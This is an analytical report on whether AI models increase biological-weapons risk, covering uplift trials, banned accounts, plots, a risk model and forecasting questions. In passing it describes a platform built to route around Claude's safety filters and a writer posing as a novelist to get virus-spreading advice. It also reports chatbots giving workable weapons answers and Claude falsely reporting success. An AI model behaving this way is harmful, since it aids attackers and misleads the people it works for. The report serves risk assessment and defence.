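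Newer trials have not yet filled these gaps. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a November trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. The trial was too small for a statistically significant result and involved no laboratory work. It also measured how much Beam adds to what Kimi K3 already offers, rather than how much AI adds to the internet. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

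### Plots, attacks and banned accounts

Biological attacks were rare long before chatbots existed. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), which covers a New York Times investigation, reports a few dozen attacks worldwide since 1970, all fairly small. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five Americans.

*From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) cites a separate count of more than 40 plots and incidents since the late 1970s involving ricin, a plant poison. None caused mass casualties, mainly because the perpetrators' preparations were crude. This count can't be added to the first because it includes plots that nobody carried out, and some cases may appear in both.

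Alexe also describes the clearest case of AI use in a plot. In November 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor from Hyderabad who had allegedly tried to make ricin in his flat with two accomplices, directed by a handler from a branch of Islamic State. He had used search engines and at least one AI chatbot to research ingredients and suppliers. Investigators concluded that he had not yet isolated any ricin. Nobody has shown that the chatbot gave him anything the search engines could not.

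In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which it had banned accounts for biological research that could support weapons development. To its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before. So the record had been empty partly because the companies holding the logs had not published any.

In one case, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. The request came through a platform that gave researchers covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the operator returned within days and later changed the platform to send sensitive questions to other companies' models.

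In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. The filters confined this work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that those models mostly gave clerical help. The other three cases involved a grant application on how a family of viruses evades immunity, a collection of venom molecules, and toxins redesigned for a national programme.

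Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the cases are not evidence of "the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". The cases are better evidence that trained scientists with possible links to states want to use these models and will evade controls to do so, whereas most of the trials test novices.

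Many more people have asked chatbots about weapons. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) reports a Wall Street Journal finding that hundreds of ChatGPT users asked how to make and use biological weapons and poisons, and received detailed, workable answers. This is a serious failure of safeguards, but we can't tell from it how many of the users were dangerous. To test a chatbot's safeguards, Alexe posed as a crime writer and asked it how to spread a virus.

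| Period | Milestones in biology | Documented AI use in plots or worrying research |
|---|---|---|
| April–May 2025 | o3 outscores expert virologists; Anthropic applies ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 | None known |
| June–August 2025 | OpenAI treats leading models as High; the novice laboratory trial finds no significant benefit | Users ask ChatGPT about biological weapons and poisons |
| November 2025 | No major new milestone | Arrests in the Hyderabad ricin plot |
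| December 2025–August 2026 | Computer-based trial finds a large benefit for novices | Anthropic disrupts five cases of worrying research |

The table leaves out attacks with explosives or ordinary chemicals. Building a bomb with a chatbot's help doesn't involve growing anything, so such a case is weak evidence of whether AI helps people make viruses. Ricin is a borderline case because it is a poison that can't spread from person to person. Without ricin, the table would contain no known plot to attack anyone.

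### Righetti's model of a lone attacker

With so few cases, anyone who wants a probability has to calculate it from separate estimates. Righetti did so for one scenario, in which one to five attackers release a virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. His model multiplies six parameters, some of which he estimates separately for people with different levels of education.

Arrows in the table below show how a value changes if AI crosses two thresholds. AI counts as an "AI Lab Coach" if it enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make an influenza virus within three months, as measured in a randomised trial. It counts as an "AI Ops Coach" if it helps such graduates write an attack plan that a panel of judges rates 7 out of 9.

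| | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share who would overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Attempts per year per million capable people | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
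| Chance that an attack causes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Resulting yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.12% → 0.24% | 0.04% → 0.87% | 0.01% → 0.26% |

The number of actors is the best-supported parameter, because Righetti could extrapolate from American data on degrees and wealth to the world. The laboratory success rate is much less certain. It depends partly on perseverance, and he assumes that 32% of people who put in one month of effort would continue for three months and only 8% for a year. AI would therefore have to help people who give up fairly quickly.

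Operational success covers problems that a trial in a well-equipped laboratory leaves out, such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police. Righetti's summary table labels these percentages as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but he defines the parameter as a success rate, and his totals fit that reading better. The percentages are the same in both scenarios, which is odd because an Ops Coach is supposed to help with operational problems.

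The radicalisation rate is the share of capable people who would try to make such a weapon in a given year. The escalation probability is the chance that the virus they choose can spread widely enough. The sixth parameter is the number of deaths if an epidemic occurs. It isn't in the table because it doesn't affect the chance of an epidemic. Righetti's central estimate is 2.5 million deaths, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million.

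The bottom row shows the product of Righetti's central values, about 0.17% at baseline and 1.4% with both coaches. He also drew many random values from a range for each parameter and got 0.15% and 1.05%. His 90% ranges are very wide, at 0.02% to 1.4% and 0.15% to 13%. Eleven reviewers, six experts and five forecasters with strong records, gave median estimates of 0.1% and 0.6%.

At baseline, about 70% of the risk comes from people with PhDs. With the coaches, 63% comes from science and engineering graduates, because there are so many of them. Nearly half of the increase depends on the assumption that graduates and others would try twice as often. If only the laboratory success rates changed, the total would reach about 0.8% instead of 1.4%. No capability test can check the assumption about how often people would try, because it concerns what they want to do.

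Righetti's model also covers only part of the danger. It leaves out states and larger groups, and its two coaches don't help anyone discover a new virus. None of the documented cases matches its scenario, since the Hyderabad cell had a handler and was making a poison, and Anthropic's five cases involved working scientists.

### What 18 months without an attack can show

No lone attacker is known to have caused an epidemic in the 18 months to the end of November 2026. To estimate how much we can learn from this, we can assume that such attacks follow a Poisson process, meaning that they occur independently and at a constant average rate. The chance of no attack in *t* years is then *e*⁻ʳᵗ, where *r* is the average number of attacks per year.

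At Righetti's baseline rate, the chance of no attack in 18 months is 99.8% (*e*^(−0.0015 × 1.5)). At the higher rate, it is 98.4% (*e*^(−0.0105 × 1.5)). The absence of attacks is therefore only 1.01 times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one. Someone who had considered the two rates equally likely would now be 50.3% confident in the lower one.

Each year without an attack is very weak evidence for the lower rate. It would take about 330 such years in a row (ln 20 ÷ 0.009) to favour the lower rate by a factor of 20, a fairly demanding standard of evidence. Even the top of Righetti's range for the higher rate, about 13% a year, would take around 24 years to reject by the same standard. An attack would be much stronger evidence, favouring the higher rate by a factor of about seven, but it would mean an epidemic and would not prove that AI had helped.

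The Poisson assumption is a simplification, because the rate would probably change as models improve and one attack might inspire others. But when both rates are so low, 18 quiet months would provide little information even under a more realistic model.

Even smaller biological attacks are too rare to show quickly whether AI has changed their rate. If "a few dozen" since 1970 means 36, there have been about 0.64 a year. If AI doubled that rate, it would typically take around 12 years of records before the evidence favoured the doubled rate over the old one by a factor of 20. By then, many other things could have changed how often people attempt such attacks.

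The higher rate also may not apply yet, because it assumes that AI has crossed both coaching thresholds. The trial by Hong and colleagues is the closest test of the first, the Lab Coach threshold, which requires an increase of 10 percentage points. The trial's result is hard to reconcile with an increase of more than about 7 points. Its participants had two months instead of three and worked with a different virus, so the comparison is rough. Still, the result suggests that the models of mid-2025 had not crossed the threshold. If so, the quiet period after their release cannot show what happens once a model does.

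The lack of biological attacks neither shows that the warnings were exaggerated nor supports them. The warnings predict few or no attacks, but they would fit equally well with almost anything that happens over the next century, so they have to rest on other evidence, such as laboratory trials and research into who tries to make biological weapons.

Expert opinion is a poor substitute for incident data. Bettelheim and Owens report a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or will do so within two to three years. Some of these experts may have secret information, but the public record they could draw on is the same near-empty one available to everyone else.

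### Forecasts that depend on a milestone

Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's study raised their estimate of the yearly chance of a major human-caused epidemic fivefold, to 1.5%, on the assumption that AI matched a top team on the Virology Capabilities Test. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, raised theirs only from 0.38% to 0.7%. Both groups' estimates cover laboratory accidents as well as attacks, so they aren't directly comparable with Righetti's.

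AI reached that milestone more than five years before most participants expected, so the higher estimates should now apply. But the exam may also have been easier for AI than the experts thought, and passing it may reveal less about laboratory work than they assumed. The weak results of the novice trial a few months later support this second reading.

The same institute asked 77 forecasters about that trial. Parry and colleagues found that virologists had expected 40% of the novices with AI to complete the core tasks and superforecasters had expected 16%, but only 5.2% did. Forecasters had therefore overestimated AI's usefulness in the laboratory, although they had underestimated its performance on the exam. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

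They also said that their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. If half of the participants succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%. They didn't expect either result soon, and predicted a success rate with AI of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

Newer models give better advice, so those predictions may be too low. In a group of 77 people, 7% would mean about five successes and 25% about 19. A single eight-week trial could distinguish these two results, but it would measure only laboratory skill, not how many people want to start an epidemic.

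## Which lessons from cyber carry over to biology

*Lessons from Cybersecurity for Biological AI Safety and Regulation* recommends that biosecurity copy cybersecurity by designing defences on the assumption that attackers will sometimes get in, and by sharing information about threats. Findings about how test scores relate to attacks are harder to transfer. Each depended on a condition in cybersecurity, such as easy retries or a large number of criminals, and there is little reason to expect the same result in biology unless that condition holds there too.

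### People with tools outrun the model alone

The Chinese spies who used Claude in September 2025 got more out of it than Anthropic's tests suggested was possible, because they built software around it and checked its work. They were skilled enough to recognise when Claude falsely reported success, and they could try again within minutes.

Novices in biology mostly lack the skill to use AI models well. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI did much better than novices without it, but AI models working alone often did better still, so the participants seem to have used the models badly. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, people with AI asked for their first materials sooner than people without it but were about equally likely to ask for the right ones. Within the AI group, heavier users were not significantly more likely to grow cells successfully.

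Trained scientists are a better match for the spies. In one of the cases Anthropic published in September 2026, a researcher had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour, including the hypothesis, experiments and statistics. AI can evidently speed up an expert's planning, but this case doesn't show whether the experiments would have worked. The lesson probably holds for experts' desk work, but it did not hold for novices in 2025, and nobody has published a test of it with experts in a laboratory.

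### Strict thresholds can fire late

The GTG-1002 espionage campaign came five months before OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity. The attackers didn't need all the capabilities the threshold describes, because people did what the model couldn't and many targets were poorly defended.

In biology, unlike in cyber, precautions have so far come before known misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI acted in mid-2025, and the first known plot involving a chatbot came to light that November. A precautionary threshold can be triggered early in any field.

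A threshold that requires proof would be much slower. Righetti's "AI Lab Coach" threshold, for example, requires a randomised trial. Hong and colleagues began one on 26 June 2025, and their paper is dated 18 February 2026, almost eight months later. By then developers had released newer models, which people could already have been misusing.

Partial ability is less useful in biology than in cybersecurity. A hacker who can manage only simple attacks can look for an easier target, but someone who can do only half the steps of making a virus can't make one. A late threshold would therefore probably miss less harm in biology than it did in cybersecurity, at least from people working alone.

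### Tests miss the tasks that misusers want

Most cyber benchmarks that involve writing code score models on writing exploits, but attackers mainly wanted malware. Anthropic could find this mismatch because it had 832 banned accounts to examine.

In biology it has published five cases. The researchers in them wanted help with grant applications, study design, data analysis and editing, and in two cases with designing toxins or venom molecules on a computer. The troubleshooting questions in the Virology Capabilities Test cover very little of this. The test is therefore a poor match for the known cases, but five cases involving working scientists are weak evidence of what a terrorist would ask for.

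Test designers therefore have to reason from the steps of an attack. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) describe these steps: an attacker forms a harmful intention and an idea, turns the idea into data such as a genome, makes a live agent from the data, grows and tests it, and releases it. They knew of no study that connected the information people get from chatbots to the later steps. Hong and colleagues have since tested some of the laboratory work. Release remains almost untested, and a realistic test of it would be unacceptable.

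### Access matters as much as ability

Up to August 2026, Anthropic found hackers misusing its weaker models but none misusing its strongest ones. This depended on Anthropic controlling who could use the strongest models and for what, and on there being no equally capable open-weight model.

The same condition holds in biology for now. Because of Anthropic's filters, the researcher who was adapting bird flu to mammals ended up using the company's weakest models. But people work around such controls. The covert research platform, for example, had a feature that diverted sensitive questions to other companies' models, and the operator's test of it counted as failed if such a question reached Claude. Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 leading models on terrorism-related requests and found that open models stripped of their safety controls complied with almost all of them.

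Of the five lessons, the one about access carries over best to biology, where physical access matters as well as access to a model. A hacker with a laptop and a good model has nearly everything needed for an attack, while a would-be bioterrorist also needs DNA, equipment and somewhere to work.

### First misuse is small and visible

The first criminal known to have used AI throughout an attack hit perhaps 17 organisations, and the damage was modest. Investigators could study the case and prepare for the next one. This was possible because the damage from hacking usually grows with the number of victims, and criminals can start with a few.

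As with cyberattacks, the number of people a poison harms depends on how large an attack the attacker planned, and the Hyderabad ricin plot was small. The number of victims of a contagious virus depends instead on how well it spreads, so the first successful attack could cause an epidemic.

Anthropic points out that the deliberate release of a virus that already circulates would be hard to distinguish from a natural outbreak. The lesson therefore carries over to poisons and to failed attempts that someone discovers, but not to contagious viruses, which are the main worry.

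### Where the two fields differ

The largest difference is in the number of willing attackers. With the central values in Righetti's model of lone attackers, people able to carry out a virus attack would attempt one about every 115 years, or about every 15 years if AI crossed both of his coaching thresholds. Murray and colleagues estimated a baseline of around 2,000 attempts a year for one kind of ransomware attack.

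Trial and error is also much slower in biology than in hacking. Suppose someone needs ten tries to get a step right. If a try takes a minute, as it might in hacking, they finish in ten minutes, but if they have to grow cells for a week each time, they need more than two months. They may also run out of materials or attract attention.

The same problem arose in a conventional weapons case. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket and then test-fired one. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. Claude could offer an explanation at once, but the group would need another launch to properly confirm it.

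Biology also has no everyday crime to learn from. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* lists sources of knowledge about AI hacking. Of these, biology has plenty of capability tests and a few disclosures from developers' logs, but nothing like the criminal forums or the thousands of investigated attacks, because so few attackers exist to talk to each other or leave traces.

Detection can also come late, because a virus spreads before the first patients are diagnosed, and materials may pass unnoticed before that. US border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it, according to *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* (Atanda, 2026).

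Finally, almost all the expected loss in biology comes from rare disasters. Righetti's baseline works out at about 2,000 expected deaths a year, yet about 99.85% of years would have no deaths from such an attack. An ordinary year's losses would therefore be a very bad guide to the next year's, whereas in cybersecurity they are a reasonable one.

### What sceptics and worriers take from cybersecurity

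Cybersecurity is close to an ideal field for AI-assisted attackers, since they need few materials, get quick feedback and can choose among millions of targets. But phishing complaints did not surge when criminals gained AI tools that write fluently, and working exploits for PHP led to few known break-ins. Ability alone was not enough in these cases, and sceptics can argue that if limited motive and means hold back hackers, they should hold back bioterrorists far more.

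Evidence from terrorist groups supports these lessons. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, interviewed former members of Boko Haram and a rival faction in Nigeria. Ingram's *The handler was the app* counts 57 interviews with 27 people. The interviewees described great enthusiasm for AI, and some said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons, but Juelich found that its use of AI "remains conventional". The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* describes how the rival faction used AI to learn to jump trenches on motorcycles. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump, so good instructions evidently did not replace practice.

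This evidence has limits. Former members may not know what the group is planning now, and Juelich herself treats the earlier interest in mass-casualty weapons as a warning. The chatbot trials that Peppin and colleagues reviewed found no significant advantage over the internet, but they used models from 2024 or earlier.

People who worry about biological misuse draw a different lesson from the same hacking cases. Anthropic had benchmarks, simulated networks and its own logs, and it still published a reassuring test result two weeks after detecting spies who were using Claude to break into companies. Biologists have less evidence, so they should expect their tests to mislead them at least as badly. If the first serious case is an epidemic, waiting for confirmed misuse would mean acting too late. This argument holds even if an attack is unlikely. On Righetti's figures, crossing both coaching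 thresholds would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year, though most years would pass without an attack.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, add that safety assessments may create a false sense of security by treating the need for tacit knowledge as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His case is good evidence that an extremist can be patient and careful, but weaker evidence about work with viruses, because building a bomb doesn't require keeping anything alive.

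The two sides disagree less than it seems, because the sceptics' evidence is mostly about how likely an attack is, while the other side's is mostly about how much warning there would be. An attack could be unlikely and still come without warning. The sceptics have the better evidence on the likelihood of an attack by novices using 2025 models, but neither side has much evidence about trained scientists using 2026 models.

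### Banned accounts

Because biological attacks are so rare, forecasters need other events to count. AI developers could publish how many accounts they ban for dangerous biology, and Anthropic has made a start with its five cases.

The reason for a ban may not reflect what the user was researching. Anthropic banned the accounts in the toxin and venom cases for evading its regional restrictions, and its biology filter had let most of the work through by design. Stricter enforcement of those restrictions could increase the number of such bans even if people's research stayed the same. A count of banned accounts can also understate the number of people involved, since one account belonged to a reseller serving more than a dozen customers.

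Interpretations of the cases also differ. Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Anthropic's Jacob Klein as saying that the company doesn't know whether the virus research in one case "was meant to be weaponised". Andrew Weber, a former US defence official who reviewed the findings before publication, called the cases examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. A forecaster could count the same disclosure as several weapons cases or none, depending on whose interpretation they accept.

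Repeated searches would be more useful than a count of bans. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. If it ran the same search every six months and sorted the results by the same rules, outsiders could see a trend. The searches would still miss people who had moved to other models.

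### Flagged DNA orders

Many laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialised companies. Some screen orders by checking who the customer is and whether the sequence resembles part of a dangerous virus or toxin. A suspicious order is much closer to a real attempt than a question to a chatbot is.

The US government will soon have better records of these orders. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes a White House policy of 5 November 2026 that takes full effect in October 2027. Covered suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA, and keep records for eight years. Flagged orders go to federal authorities such as the FBI, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems, so either agency could publish a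 yearly total.

That total would need careful reading because legitimate researchers also order sequences from dangerous organisms, and a flagged order doesn't show whether the customer used AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* explains that the policy applies only to buyers with federal life-science funding. A privately funded buyer can therefore use a supplier that doesn't screen.

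*Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cites an expert estimate that 20% of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. If all orders were screened and the newly screened ones were no more suspicious than the rest, flags would rise by 25% with no increase in danger. A jump in flags after October 2027 could easily have this cause. Someone with bad intentions would also look for suppliers that don't screen, so the orders that matter most are the most likely to be missing from the count.

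Publishing too much screening data could help bad actors get around screening. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a goal that more than 80% of providers screen both orders and customers by 2030. It also calls for "strategic ambiguity", so that a bad actor can't easily find out which providers might let an order through. Publishing the number of flags at each company would undermine that ambiguity, but publishing a single national total probably would not.

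Other countries could eventually publish totals too. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and expects access to the American market may encourage suppliers elsewhere to screen. Comparing the totals would be risky unless the countries used the same list of dangerous sequences.

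### Documented plots

Police and courts publish the details of some plots, and research groups collect them. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, reports at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. It covers plots of every kind, so a forecaster would have to pick out any biological ones. It also excludes the Hyderabad case, which was outside those regions.

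A plotter who used a chatbot did not necessarily get useful help from it. As more people use chatbots, more plotters will too, and police will find the conversations on their devices. The number of known plots involving chatbots could therefore rise even if AI made no plot more dangerous.

Automated databases add more errors. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, carries an AI-generated label and calls AI's role in deaths and damage "pivotal". The entry combines many uses by groups and individuals, so it can't be used to count plots, and a person needs to check a causal claim this strong before it is used to resolve a forecasting question.

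### Uplift trials

Developers, government institutes and independent laboratories can all run uplift trials. Of the four substitutes, only these trials directly measure what AI adds, provided they have a proper comparison group. Peppin and colleagues describe an early study in which students used chatbots to plan a biological attack. The study concluded that AI would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible, but it had no comparison group that used only the internet.

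Participants' opinions about whether AI helped them are a poor substitute for measured results. During the trial by Hong and colleagues, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it did. A survey of only the people without AI would have made it look increasingly valuable.

Trials also become outdated quickly, and a company that runs one privately could publish the result only if it is reassuring. Registering the plan in advance makes such selective publication harder to hide.

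### Rewriting a weak forecasting question

The question "Will an AI model match experts on a virology test?" doesn't specify the test, the experts or the number of attempts, and on the best-known test the answer has been yes since April 2025. The question is also only about test performance, and Anthropic writes that judging AI's contribution to biological risk takes more than knowing "how well it performs on a quiz".

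A better version, written in December 2026, has four parts.

| Part | Question | Deadline | Resolving source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone | Will a model correctly answer at least 66% of a new set of virology troubleshooting questions, with one attempt at each? | 30 June 2027 | Results published by SecureBio |
| Access | Will an open-weight model reach the same score on the same questions? | 31 December 2027 | Results published by SecureBio or AISI |
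| Uplift | In a randomised trial of a model that reached the milestone, will the share of novices who complete a set of harmless laboratory tasks be at least 10 percentage points higher with AI than with the internet alone? | 31 December 2028 | The first published trial with at least 280 participants and a plan registered in advance |
| Attempt | Will prosecutors in any country charge someone with trying to make a biological agent or toxin to harm people, and state that an AI model gave that person information on making or obtaining it? | Charges filed from 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2028 | Charge sheet or court record |

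For the milestone, "new" means at least 100 questions that were still unpublished when the model's training ended, so the model can't have seen the answers. The 66% cut-off is three times the expert average on the existing test. SecureBio, which designed that test, would have to write the new questions. If it doesn't, the forecasting question should be cancelled instead of resolving "no", because the lack of a test isn't evidence that the model is weak.

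The deadline for access is six months after the deadline for the milestone. In cybersecurity, one leading open-weight model was about four to seven months behind Anthropic's models, so with a six-month gap the answer is uncertain enough to be worth forecasting.

The 10 percentage points in the uplift question come from Righetti's threshold. If 5% of novices succeed without AI and 15% with it, a trial needs about 140 people in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. That is nearly twice the size of the trial by Hong and colleagues. This question should also be cancelled if nobody publishes a suitable trial.

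The attempt question includes poisons because attempts to make contagious viruses are too rare on their own. One known case from the 23 months between January 2025 and November 2026, the Hyderabad plot, would roughly qualify. At that rate, the chance of at least one more in two years is about 65% (1 − *e*^(−24/23)). A rate based on one case is extremely uncertain, but the answer is at least not a near-certain "no". Requiring prosecutors to describe what the AI provided excludes cases in which a plotter merely had access to a chatbot.

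Forecasters should answer the attempt question twice, once assuming the trial finds the 10-point benefit and once assuming it doesn't. Someone who gives 70% and 65% thinks laboratory uplift has little to do with whether people try, while answers of 80% and 40% mean the forecaster thinks it matters a lot. The order of events would also be informative. If models reach the milestone and the trial finds no benefit, the exam will have given a false alarm about novices' laboratory skills, as it did in 2025. If prosecutors bring a case before any trial finds a benefit, the uplift threshold may have been triggered late, as the strict thresholds were in cybersecurity.
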